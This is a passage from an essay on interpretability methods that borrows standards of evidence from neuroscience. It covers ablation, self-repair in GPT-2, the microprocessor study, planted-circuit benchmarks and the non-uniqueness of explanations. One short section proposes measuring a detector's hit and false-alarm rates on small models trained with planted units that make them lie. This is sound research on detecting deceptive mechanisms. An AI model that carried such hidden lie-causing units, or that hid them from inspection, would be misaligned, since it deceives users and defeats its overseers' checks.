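In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues found that highly selective units in image classifiers matter no more than other units to overall accuracy. But overall accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure. If a network sorts pictures into 1,000 equally common categories, and deleting a unit lowers accuracy in just one of them by 50 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points.

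Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, deleted each of the 4,096 units in one late layer of AlexNet, one at a time. More selective units tended to matter less (the correlation was −0.43), and deleting some of them slightly improved the network's overall performance. But among 597 selective units of this kind, deleting one typically made the network worse at the unit's preferred category and better at the others. In the next layer, the correlation between selectivity and importance was only −0.09.

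Other results also depended on what the researchers deleted and measured. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that one group confirmed the original finding for single units, but found that selectivity seemed useful when they deleted many units together. Another group found that units selective for edge orientation were more important than less selective ones. Redundancy could explain the first group's results.

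Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training instead of deleting units afterwards. They added a term to the loss:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

Selectivity here is the index from the tone example, averaged over the units in each layer and then over all layers except the last. A negative α penalises selective units. In one network, this penalty could reduce average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 per cent. In another, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2 per cent. The selectivity did not appear to have moved to other directions in the layers' activity.

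So a network can learn to classify pictures with hardly any class-selective units in its middle layers. But an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has, since a network with few of them may have learned to classify pictures in a different way.

Hu and colleagues, who include Ratan Murty, cite a 2026 study by Dipani and Ratan Murty as further evidence that selectivity predicts importance poorly. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports a related problem in a vision transformer, a type of image network. In its late layers, the features most active for a category often did not drive the network's answer, and some counted against it. The researchers could disrupt one category more selectively when they chose features by their estimated contribution to the answer than when they chose them by activity.

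### Self-repair in language models

When researchers remove part of a language model, later parts often make up for some of the loss. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They found attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) that copy the right name, "Mary", to the output. When they disabled these heads, "backup" heads that had previously done little performed much of the same function. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers and called it the Hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without randomly switching parts off, so the effect does not depend on that kind of training.

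The model's weights stay the same during these experiments, so the recovery is not due to learning, as it may be in the monkeys. One cause is the rescaling that many models apply before they calculate their output. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, 3 and 4, which both support the right answer. The model divides each by the length of the list, √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the total support is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. If a researcher removes the 3, the length falls to 4 and the other number becomes 4/4 = 1. The support falls by 0.4 instead of the 0.6 that the first number contributed, so rescaling has offset a third of the loss.

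McGrath and colleagues described another cause of self-repair. Some late layers reduce the score of whichever word currently scores highest, and they reduce it by less if an ablation has weakened that word. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that self-repair is usually incomplete and varies considerably between inputs. An ablation therefore measures the part's contribution minus the repair, so a small effect may mean that the part contributes little or that the model compensates for most of the loss.

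Redundancy has much the same result without any repair. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words. Ablating this unit hardly changed the model's predictions. The two kinds of word are also separated by a direction in the first layer's output, and removing that direction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random one. This suggests that many units share the information. But the damage was only 1.6 times as large at function words as elsewhere, so the direction probably affects other things too. A random direction is also a lenient control, as random units were in the search for language units.

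### Twelve units and "The Lion King"

In a demonstration in Cammarata's 2026 essay for Goodfire, Qwen3-32B correctly answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. When 18 units that seemed related to the film were removed, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and gave "Scar" a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random units from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines how much we can infer about the units from such a result. It is a single-author preprint, and the models have only 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz chose groups of 12 units and tested all 4,096 (2¹²) subsets of each group. He did not test Goodfire's 18 units.

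In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Yavuz measured the margin, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for the wrong one.

| What happens to the 12 units | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
| Set to zero | −27% |
| Set to their average on separate questions | Close to 0 |
| Replaced with their values from other capital questions | Close to 0 |
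| 12 random units set to zero instead | Close to 0 |

The first and last rows give the same kind of evidence as the *Lion King* demonstration. The group also passed other checks. The units' individual effects added up almost exactly, and zeroing the same units reduced the margin by 24 per cent on ten new questions. But the group carries no detectable information about which city is the right answer, because its values from a question about another country work just as well.

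This is because the units' activity hardly varied. Its typical size was 2.53, and its typical difference from the average for other questions was 0.12. Suppose the margin rises by 0.4 for every 1.0 of activity. Reducing an activity of 2.5 to zero then lowers the margin by 1, while increasing it to 2.6 raises the margin by only 0.04. These units seem to provide steady support, like Nif in the toy example. They may still carry information that all the capital questions share, such as that the answer should be a city or a letter. To test that, Yavuz would need to replace their values with values from a different kind of question.

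The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz recorded the units' activity while the model answered only the first step ("Who is the main character?"), then copied that activity into the run with the full question. The table shows the number of questions for which the model then preferred the first-step answer, such as "Simba".

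| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Preference changed by the 12 chosen units | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Preference changed by 12 random units | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two subsets with no unit in common could each change it | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Smallest subset that worked for *The Lion King* | 4 units | 8 units | 7 units |

These groups depend on the question, since they had much less effect on other two-step questions, even when Yavuz copied in the matching first-step activity. But copying in activity from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin, by about half as much as the first-step activity did, so part of the effect is general disruption rather than a signal for "Simba".

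The subsets with no unit in common suggest that a group of 12 is not one indispensable mechanism, but they don't necessarily mean that the model stores the same information twice. Whether the same 12 units contain such subsets can depend on the model's initial confidence. Suppose each unit can lower the margin by 0.5, and the effects add up. If the margin is 2, any five units can change the preference, so two separate groups of five can each do it. If the margin is 4, it takes nine units, and any two groups of nine out of 12 must overlap.

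Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Among questions where the full group changed the preference, separate subsets worked for 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this difference needs checking on new questions. He also identified the separate subsets by the margin alone, without checking what answer the model would write. The study used only one random group per question and changed activity only at the last word or word fragment of the prompt.

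### Predicting what should stay the same

If we claim that a group of units carries the answer to a question, we should predict different results for different interventions. In the table, "backup" means another group that carries the same answer and can replace the first.

| What the group does | Set it to zero | Copy from a question with the same answer | Copy from a question with a different answer | Set it and any backup to zero |
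|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the answer, no backup | Harm | No change | Shift to the other answer | Harm |
| Carries the answer, with a backup | Little harm | No change | Little or no shift | Harm |
| Gives steady support | Harm | No change | No change | Harm |
| Does nothing relevant | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Zeroing alone cannot distinguish the first row from the third, or the second from the last. Resampling distinguishes the first two explanations of harm, as long as the two questions are otherwise similar. The last column requires the researcher to find the backup, which may be difficult. The "no change" entries are as important as the others, because an intervention that disrupts everything would also produce the predicted harm.

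*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports such a test in GPT-2, using SAE features that each respond to one name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Ablating a feature lowered the margin by an average of 0.67 when its name was the right answer and had almost no effect on other sentences. The overall margin was 3.71, so each feature contributes to the answer, but the model doesn't depend on it entirely.

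The control tasks should differ from the main task only in the property in question. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) counts an attention head as specialised only if removing it harms the target task more than it harms three matched control tasks. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* used the same kind of control with monkeys that compared either the number or the colour of items on a screen. Silencing one parietal area slowed their responses, but the effect did not differ significantly between the two tasks. Without the colour task, the result would have looked like evidence that the area is needed for judging number.

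A mathematical model can make the predictions more precise. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* proposed that the superior colliculus, a structure that helps to control eye movements, detects when LIP's activity is high enough to end a decision. If so, silencing the colliculus on one side should make a monkey need more evidence to choose the target on the opposite side, without changing how much it needs to choose the other target. The monkey should therefore choose the opposite target less often and more slowly. The researchers fitted the model to the monkeys' choices and response times, and found that the evidence needed to choose that target had risen by about 32 per cent. A drug that only made the monkeys drowsy would have slowed their choices of both targets.

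## The microprocessor study: testing the methods on a known system

Nobody knows exactly how a monkey decides which way the dots are moving, so neuroscientists can't look up the right answer when two experiments on LIP disagree. They can test their methods on a man-made device, because its workings are known. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether his colleagues' methods would let them repair a broken radio. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried a similar idea on a computer chip, analysing it as neuroscientists analyse brains and comparing the results with its design.

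### A chip that runs three video games

The chip was the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. A team of enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or switches, connect. Their simulation is accurate enough to run old games, and it let Jonas and Kording read or change the state of every transistor.

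Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on other parts. Registers hold numbers, an arithmetic unit adds them, and a clock synchronizes the steps. Each part consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would produce this kind of explanation.

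The chip's "behaviours" were *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The games ran for ten seconds from startup. Nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and had no joystick.

| Analysis | Result | What the design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity: group transistors by their wiring | Several "types", including some that store a state and some that control registers | There is one physical type, and the groups reflect its use in different circuits |
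| Lesions: disable one transistor at a time | 186 are needed for only one game | No transistor has the job of running a particular game |
| Tuning: compare switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors are strongly tuned | The five published examples are not directly involved in setting that brightness |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak between pairs, strong across the group, as in brains | The transistors interact in very simple ways |
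| Average activity of each region | Rhythms that differ between regions, as in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality: does one region's past help to predict another's activity? | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, and two parts of the decoder affect each other | The first is true and the second is false |
| Dimensionality reduction: summarise all the transistors as six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

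Jonas and Kording suspect that the transistors' tuning to brightness came from differences between stages of a game. A transistor that switches more often while a dark title screen is loading would seem tuned to dark pixels, just as a neuron in the striatum whose firing rate drifts can seem to track the value of a left turn.

### A "Donkey Kong transistor"

For the lesions, Jonas and Kording locked each transistor in the "on" position and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

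| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | About 1,565 |

It would be misleading to call some of the 186 "*Donkey Kong* transistors", because they belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders. Suppose a locked transistor stops the adder from carrying a 1 out of the fourth binary digit. The chip still gets 7 + 8 = 15 right, because 0111 + 1000 = 1111 needs no carrying. But 9 + 8 comes out as 1 instead of 17, because 1001 + 1000 needs the missing carry. If only *Donkey Kong* adds 9 and 8 before its first picture, it will be the only game to fail. The transistor is necessary for that game, but it carries information about a sum, and *Pitfall* might need it a minute later.

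Statistical corrections would not remove this mistake, because it comes from mislabeling correct results. The simulated chip does the same thing every time, so all 186 results would replicate exactly.

### Is the test fair?

A chip differs from a brain in ways that might make the methods work on only one of them. A typical neuron has thousands of inputs, while a transistor has three terminals. The chip also has little redundancy. Locking a single transistor stopped all three games in 44 per cent of cases, and nobody would expect that from disabling single neurons in the cortex.

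Jonas and Kording agree that we should be careful about generalising from chips to brains, but reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has fewer parts, no randomness and no limits on what an experimenter can record or change. Brains also have rhythms, and modules whose inputs and outputs change with the task. The reply is convincing for the errors described above, because an adder made of neurons would mislead an experimenter in the same way. Redundancy would, however, make such results rarer for single cells.

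A better experimenter would also vary the inputs and the tasks. With a program that only added pairs of numbers, the experimenter would see that locking the transistor makes 9 + 8 come out wrong but doesn't affect 7 + 8, and could infer from the pattern of errors that the carry is missing. Jonas and Kording accept that isolating one computation would have made the lesions more informative, but they used whole games because neuroscientists can rarely get an animal to perform a single computation. Their study therefore shows the problems with what they call the "naïve use" of these methods, and a lesion study with well-matched control tasks would be less vulnerable to them.

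Some of the methods did recover real structure, including the transistors that store a state, the clock and one of the influences between regions. Jonas and Kording say this is far from a satisfying explanation of the chip. That is a demanding standard for any single analysis, and the clock would be a useful first clue. However, they recognised the clock by comparing the six patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and someone without the chip's design could not have told the true influence from the false one. Jonas and Kording therefore recommend showing that a method recovers the known answer on a system like this before trusting it on a brain.

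### Place cells in networks that don't navigate

We can also test a method on a system that lacks the mechanism in question. Neuroscientists studying how rats find their way have described place cells, head-direction cells (which fire when the animal faces a particular way) and border cells (which fire near a wall). In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love looked for such cells in networks built to recognise objects in photographs.

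They made a virtual room and took pictures from 289 spots, facing 24 directions at each. They fed these 6,936 pictures to several networks, some trained and some with random weights, and applied criteria from earlier studies of spatial cells to their units. Many units met the criteria, even in networks with random weights, and most were tuned to a mixture of properties such as place and direction.

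This happens because pictures from neighbouring spots look alike, so a unit's activity tends to change gradually as the camera moves. For example, if a unit responds to red and the room has a red door, its activity will peak near the door. It may then look like a place cell or a border cell.

Decoders trained on 30 per cent of the spots could estimate the camera's position at the others far better than guessing. When Luo, Mok and Love removed the most place-like units and trained new decoders on the rest, accuracy hardly changed, and removing random units had about the same effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoder reduced accuracy more, so the units that mattered most for decoding location were not the ones that looked most like place cells.

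The journal's reviewers thought the conclusions went too far. One objected that the place units were more weakly tuned than real place cells and that most also depended on direction, unlike many real ones. Another pointed out that spatial cells in rodents keep working in the dark, where a network that relies on pictures would have no useful input. When a landmark moves, a rat's head-direction cells all shift together, including those for directions facing away from it. Separate responses to the scenery would not explain this. The study also left out grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points.

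Luo, Mok and Love replied that they were offering a null model, not a theory of the brain. This defends "inevitability" well, because if random networks pass a criterion, passing it is poor evidence that a cell belongs to a navigation system, and physiologists need to show that real cells exceed the null model. It defends "superfluousness" less well, because training a new decoder after removing units shows that the remaining units carry information about location, but not which units an animal uses. One reviewer cited experiments in which manipulating such cells changed animals' spatial behaviour.

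### Networks with a planted algorithm

Researchers who study artificial networks can build ones whose workings they already know, as with the 6502. Tracr, a program from 2023, translates a short algorithm directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, consists of small transformers trained so that chosen parts carry out a specified algorithm. Researchers can then test a method for finding circuits, the parts and connections that produce a behaviour, by checking its results against the known circuit.

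*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such methods on ten InterpBench models. ACDC replaces the signal on one connection at a time and discards the connection if the output hardly changes. EAP estimates all these effects at once from the output's sensitivity to small changes, and EAP-IG averages that sensitivity over a series of intermediate inputs. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep.

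Every method had to return a circuit of the same size as the planted one. Geng and colleagues then resampled the signals on all other connections and counted how often the circuit still gave the full model's answer. These are averages of their results for the ten models:

| Circuit | Average agreement | Agreement on the worst model |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Planted circuit | 99.0% | 97.3% |
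| Edge-SP | 98.2% | 93.9% |
| ACDC | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| EAP | 86.7% | 25.8% |

EAP clearly fails on some models, and the other methods seem to do well. But EAP-IG's circuits agree with the model slightly more often than the planted circuit does, so we can't conclude from high agreement that a method has found the right circuit. On one model, 30 runs of EAP-IG produced 30 different circuits, at most one of which can be the planted circuit, yet their average agreement with the model was 100 per cent. The differences may be harmless, since Geng and colleagues' version of the planted circuit includes every outgoing connection from its parts, and some of those may do nothing. Counting the planted connections in each circuit would be a more direct test.

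Researchers often choose between circuits by their faithfulness scores. Geng and colleagues calculated these scores from output probabilities, and checked how often the higher-scoring circuit in a pair agreed with the model on fewer new prompts. With resampling, this happened in 2.5 to 16.2 per cent of pairs, depending on the method that had produced the circuits. Most of these mistakes were trivial, with an average loss of less than 0.4 percentage points. Setting the other signals to zero was much riskier. In one model, the worse circuit then scored higher in 72 per cent of comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered version of it, with an average loss of 61 points.

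Geng and colleagues blame the unusual inputs that the remaining parts receive when everything around them changes. They corrected 96 of 100 wrong choices by restoring some of the original signals. The corrections also held on new prompts, although the search allowed up to 50 attempts for each pair.

Success on a planted circuit is only a minimum requirement. *MIB* (2025), another benchmark, notes that models with hand-made circuits perform relatively simple tasks. In Geng and colleagues' tests with resampling, the worse circuit received the better faithfulness score in 8.7 per cent of pairs from models with planted circuits and 18.0 per cent of pairs from ordinary language models.

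### Known features for sparse autoencoders

Researchers test SAEs on artificial activity generated from features they chose. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) pairs each of the SAE's directions with a different true direction and averages the similarity of the pairs, so a perfect match scores 1. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a second score, which measures whether an SAE feature is active on the same examples as the true feature. The two scores can conflict. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the number of active features that gives the best directions differs from the number that best matches the examples on which the true features are active.

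The results also depend heavily on the artificial data. Most SAEs missed over 90 per cent of the 3,200 known features in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues. When the researchers tried a simpler version of the data, one type of SAE recovered nearly all the features, but the other three still recovered almost none. We can therefore learn little from a recovery rate unless the artificial features resemble those in real models, and nobody has a list of the real ones to compare them with.

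### Thousands of explanations that fit

The researcher chooses the right answer in a planted model, but several explanations may fit an ordinary network equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

The first network Méloux and colleagues studied had two middle layers of three units and computed exclusive-or. They tried every possible sub-network and found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly on their own. They then labelled the units in each one as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in every way consistent with the units' activity. This produced 45,543 labellings in total, an average of about 536 per sub-network.

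An invented network with two inputs and two middle units, U and W, shows how one circuit can have two sets of labels. U adds the two inputs. W does the same, subtracts 0.5 and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is 3U − 4W, and an output above 0.5 counts as "yes".

| Inputs that are 1 | U | W | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

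U is an OR gate if we count it as "on" at 1 or more, and an AND gate if we count it as "on" only at 2. The same is true of W. So one explanation is that the network answers "yes" when U (OR) is on and W (AND) is off. Another is that it answers "yes" when W (OR) is on and U (AND) is off. Both explanations are right for every input.

Resampling can distinguish the two explanations. We run the network with both inputs at 0, so that W is 0, but copy in U = 1 from a run with one input at 1. The first explanation predicts "yes", because OR is on and AND is off. The second predicts "no", because both gates are off. The output is 3, so the first explanation is right.

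Interventions on the trained network still left many possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for exclusive-or, swapped values between runs of the network, and looked for units that behaved like the algorithms' steps. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. Widening the middle layers from two units to five raised the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, probably because it left fewer spare units.

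These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and some of their circuits may differ only by a redundant connection. A problem with four possible inputs also constrains an explanation far less than ordinary text would. The researchers acknowledge that larger models may behave differently, but argue that someone has to show why the problem would disappear. They still found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

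Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Another reply is that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to correct a fault, provided the explanation keeps working on new inputs. But finding out whether U computes OR requires evidence against the alternative.

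*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) both recommend that researchers report all the explanations that still fit. *Position* compares the problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Before the resampling experiment, someone studying the invented network should report only that one unit can be read as OR and the other as AND.

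### Hit rates for a method

We need to measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate of a method for finding mechanisms, just as we do for a Monarch detector. Suppose a researcher has a method for locating units that make a language model lie. To measure these rates, they could test it on, say, 20 small models trained so that planted units cause lies about one topic, and 20 similar models without such units.

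| | Finds the planted units | Reports "lying" units in a model without them | Strength of a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Raises the odds 18-fold |
| Method B | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Raises the odds 1.2-fold |

Both methods would look equally good if the researcher tested only the first 20 models. Some of the planted mechanisms should include backup units, because compensation hid the effects of silencing in monkeys and of ablation in GPT-2.

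## What carries over to artificial networks and what does not

Neuroscientists can't build 20 brains with a planted mechanism and 20 without, but researchers can do something close to this with small artificial networks. Each of the nine cases led to a standard of evidence, and most of these standards are easier to meet in an artificial network. The table gives the question behind each standard, the test used to answer it and roughly how much effort the test takes.

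| Standard (case) | Question | Test | Cost in a brain | Cost in an artificial network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the whole range (edge detectors) | Does the label predict responses to new inputs? | Predict strong, weak and absent responses in advance | Hours with each cell | Minutes of computing |
| Report error rates (concept cells) | How often is the unit active without X, or inactive with it? | Hit and false-alarm rates at a stated threshold | About a hundred pictures per session | Millions of inputs, if someone can label them |
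| Compare the unit with the population (mixed selectivity) | Is a single unit the right thing to describe? | Decode and intervene with the unit, with groups and with other directions | Recording from hundreds of cells | Low, but there are endless directions to try |
| Test the closest rival (mirror neurons) | Would another label predict the same responses? | Find a situation where the labels disagree | Months of training for each animal | New prompts, once someone has thought of the rival |
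| Dissociate, and use base rates (fusiform face area) | Is the unit specific to X, and how much does its activity tell us? | Look for a double dissociation; apply Bayes' rule | Rare patients, or surgery on animals | Low, but base rates in ordinary use may be unknown |
| Run the search on a null model (dead salmon) | Would the search find such a unit anyway? | Correct for the number of tests; repeat on random networks | Correction is free, but no untrained copy of a brain exists | Low, because random copies need no training |
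| Keep the data's structure (action values) | How many independent samples are there? | Shuffle whole sessions or documents | Days for each extra session | More documents |
| Replace activity as well as removing it (motion and decisions) | Do later stages use the information? | Resampling, matched controls, a search for backups | Surgery, drugs or light-sensitive neurons | Low for one unit, but the number of combinations grows fast |
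| Try the method on a known system (microprocessor) | Does the method find mechanisms only where they exist? | Models with and without a planted mechanism | No brain has a known answer | Training small models, which may not resemble large ones |

Much of the remaining effort in the last column goes into labelling inputs and thinking of rival explanations, where more computing power helps less.

### What an artificial network allows

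In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Chris Olah (2021) lists six advantages that interpretability researchers like him have over neuroscientists. For example, interpretability researchers can record every unit in a network on millions of inputs, then return to the same units and find them unchanged. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that recordings of almost every neuron, each measured individually, exist only for the worm *C. elegans* and the zebrafish. It also cites a recording of up to a million mouse neurons at once, which is between 1 and 2 per cent of the mouse brain.

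An artificial unit gives the same value every time it receives the same picture, so one run per picture is enough to measure its response. A neuron's response varies, so a researcher has to average over many showings. Suppose a neuron averages 5 impulses for one picture and 6 for another, and the variance of each count equals its mean. After n showings of each picture, the standard error of the difference is √(11/n), so it takes 44 showings of each before the difference is twice its standard error. Even without this measurement noise, a researcher still needs many pictures to find out whether a difference holds for other pictures of the same kinds.

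The weights of an artificial network are also available, whereas Olah points out that even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would not show how strong each connection is. A researcher who understands a small circuit in a network should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. A discussion of *Zoom In*, an essay on circuits, notes that this makes claims about circuits falsifiable, though those claims cover much less than claims about a whole model's behaviour.

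Image networks reuse the same weights at every position in an image, which greatly reduces the number of distinct units. Olah compares about 150 million neurons in human V1 with about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, few enough to study one by one. Language models also reuse their weights at every position in a text, but even Llama 3.1 8B has far too many units to study individually.

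Researchers can set any unit in an artificial network to any value, and different laboratories can examine the same unit, whereas nobody can study the neuron that fired for Jennifer Aniston again. The remaining advantage Olah cited, feature visualisation, looks weaker now than it did in 2021. He argued that anything in a synthesised image must be there because it made the unit more active, but Geirhos showed, by altering networks, that such an image can have little to do with how the unit responds to photographs.

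Researchers can also retrain a network from different random starting weights, which would be like raising the same animal several times. Making a copy with random weights for a null model takes almost no compute, but retraining a network costs as much as training the original, so hardly anyone can afford to do it for the largest models. People outside the company that owns a model may not have access to its activity.

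### What is missing

Neurons come in types that differ in shape, chemistry and where they send their fibres. In Hirokawa's rats, the cells that send fibres to the striatum carried a signal about only one decision variable, so researchers could use anatomy to check the clusters independently of the responses. The units in an MLP layer all apply the same activation function, and we can shuffle them, along with their weights, without changing the output. Their order is therefore arbitrary. In MT, neighbouring cells prefer the same direction, so experimenters could stimulate them together, but an artificial network usually has no equivalent arrangement.

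Brain regions specialise in fairly consistent ways. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* suggests that this gives researchers a rough idea, before they study a neuron, of what it is likely to be doing. In a language model, the best substitutes for brain region are probably a unit's layer and whether it belongs to attention or an MLP, but these narrow down the possibilities much less.

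Comparisons between species also provide evidence. If cats, monkeys and many other mammals have orientation-tuned cells, the tuning is probably useful. Mineault and colleagues explain that evolution has conserved many principles of brain organisation, but that artificial networks have no true inheritance or comparable process of development. The closest substitute is what Olah, in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, calls "universality": separately trained networks learn the same features and connect them with much the same weights.

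Universality is good evidence that a feature is not a fluke of one training run. It is weaker evidence that the feature is useful, because networks with similar designs and training data may share useless features too. Even random networks contained units that looked like place cells. Researchers also need to decide whether they expect the same algorithm to recur or the same parts carrying it out. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes while the parts changed.

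An artificial network also lacks a natural set of inputs. A physiologist can film what a cat sees in a day and show it to other cats. A language model may receive a contract, a Python error message or a poem in Welsh, and a unit's false-alarm rate can differ for each. Suppose the rate is 8 per cent for patents and 0.1 per cent for everything else. The overall rate is then 0.5 per cent if one document in 20 is a patent, and 1.7 per cent if one in five is. The training data could serve as the natural set, but companies seldom publish them, and users' prompts may be quite different. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) recommends testing explanations on realistic prompts, which vary more than those in controlled experiments, but researchers still have to choose whose prompts to use.

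### Four proposals

Leavitt and Morcos focus on how researchers formulate a hypothesis. They start with the claim that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function, which is too vague to test. A slightly better version predicts that such neurons exist, and the next predicts that ablating them will reduce accuracy. The strongest version predicts that ablating curve-selective neurons will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. It also includes the alternative that the network relies more on directions spread across units, in which case removing those directions should reduce accuracy more.

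One of their case studies is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly explain a network's answer. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after the researchers replaced all the network's weights with random ones. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, so they looked sensible but gave little information about the network.

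Vilas et al. and He et al. prefer to define the behaviour before looking for units. Both use a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, which distinguishes the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the parts that carry out the algorithm. Vilas et al. add a level for basic operations. Their example is a model that completes "The capital of France is". One possible algorithm adds points to words associated with France and to words associated with capitals, then picks the word with the highest total. If each association is worth 3 points, Paris scores 6, while Lyon and Rome score 3 each. Researchers then look for units that could do this, and subject the explanation to "severe tests", which would probably expose it if it were wrong.

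Hu and colleagues start with whatever a method has found. They first ask how far the result depends on the method of measurement, and then apply five principles:

1. Treat the choice of unit, feature or population as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information the model uses.
3. Distinguish having an effect from having a particular role.
4. Find out how the roles depend on one another.
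5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and models, and reconsider the original choice of unit.

An experiment by Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) illustrates the fourth principle. Mice had to remember a planned movement during a delay. When the researchers briefly silenced the relevant motor area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the delay ended. Either side could therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other, which experiments on one side alone would not have established.

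Under all four proposals, a correlation is not enough to establish a function, and predictions must be able to fail. The proposals differ more on where to begin. Defining the behaviour first makes it harder to invent a label after seeing the responses, but it may lead researchers to overlook a mechanism they hadn't imagined. In 2020 Leavitt and Morcos advised researchers to focus on properties spread across many units, whereas Hu and colleagues would decide that from the evidence. A small group of units was enough for subject-verb agreement in Llama, which suggests that Hu and colleagues' approach is wiser.

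The proposals give more guidance on the kinds of evidence researchers need than on the amount. A researcher could follow much of this guidance and still not report a false-alarm rate. The case for the proposals also rests mainly on examples and argument. A better test would be to give the same planted models to researchers with and without one of these checklists, then count each group's mistakes.

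### Neuroscience has not explained the brain

A sceptic might doubt that neuroscience has useful advice to give, since it still can't explain the brain. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) acknowledges that neuroscientists have little empirical evidence that their tools find what they are looking for. Vilas and colleagues quote a critic who says that attempts to explain the mind by mapping all the brain's connections "overpromised and underdelivered". The sceptic could add that neuroscientists developed their rules because they had too little data, and that researchers who can read every weight in a network would do better to develop their own.

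This is a serious objection to copying neuroscience's methods of discovery. It applies much less to rules for rejecting bad claims, because those rules depend on statistics and logic, and we can check them. In simulated data, session permutation removed most of the false action-value neurons, and showing this didn't require understanding the striatum. But the same test also missed most of the true ones. Strict rules discard real findings, and a claim that passes all of them may still explain very little.

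Lindsay proposes testing neuroscience's tools on artificial networks. A result counts as a full success only if it suggests a new experiment and that experiment confirms the result. For example, an analysis of a network that reads handwritten digits might separate activity related to the digit from activity related to noise in the image. If the separation is real, removing the noise-related activity should improve the network's accuracy.

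She prefers trained networks whose algorithm nobody knows to networks with planted mechanisms, because researchers who know the answer may steer their analysis towards it, and because planted mechanisms tend to be simple. Hiding the answer from whoever runs the analysis would solve the first problem. The simplicity of planted mechanisms is harder to avoid, so it makes sense to use both kinds of network.

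### Prediction and control without representation

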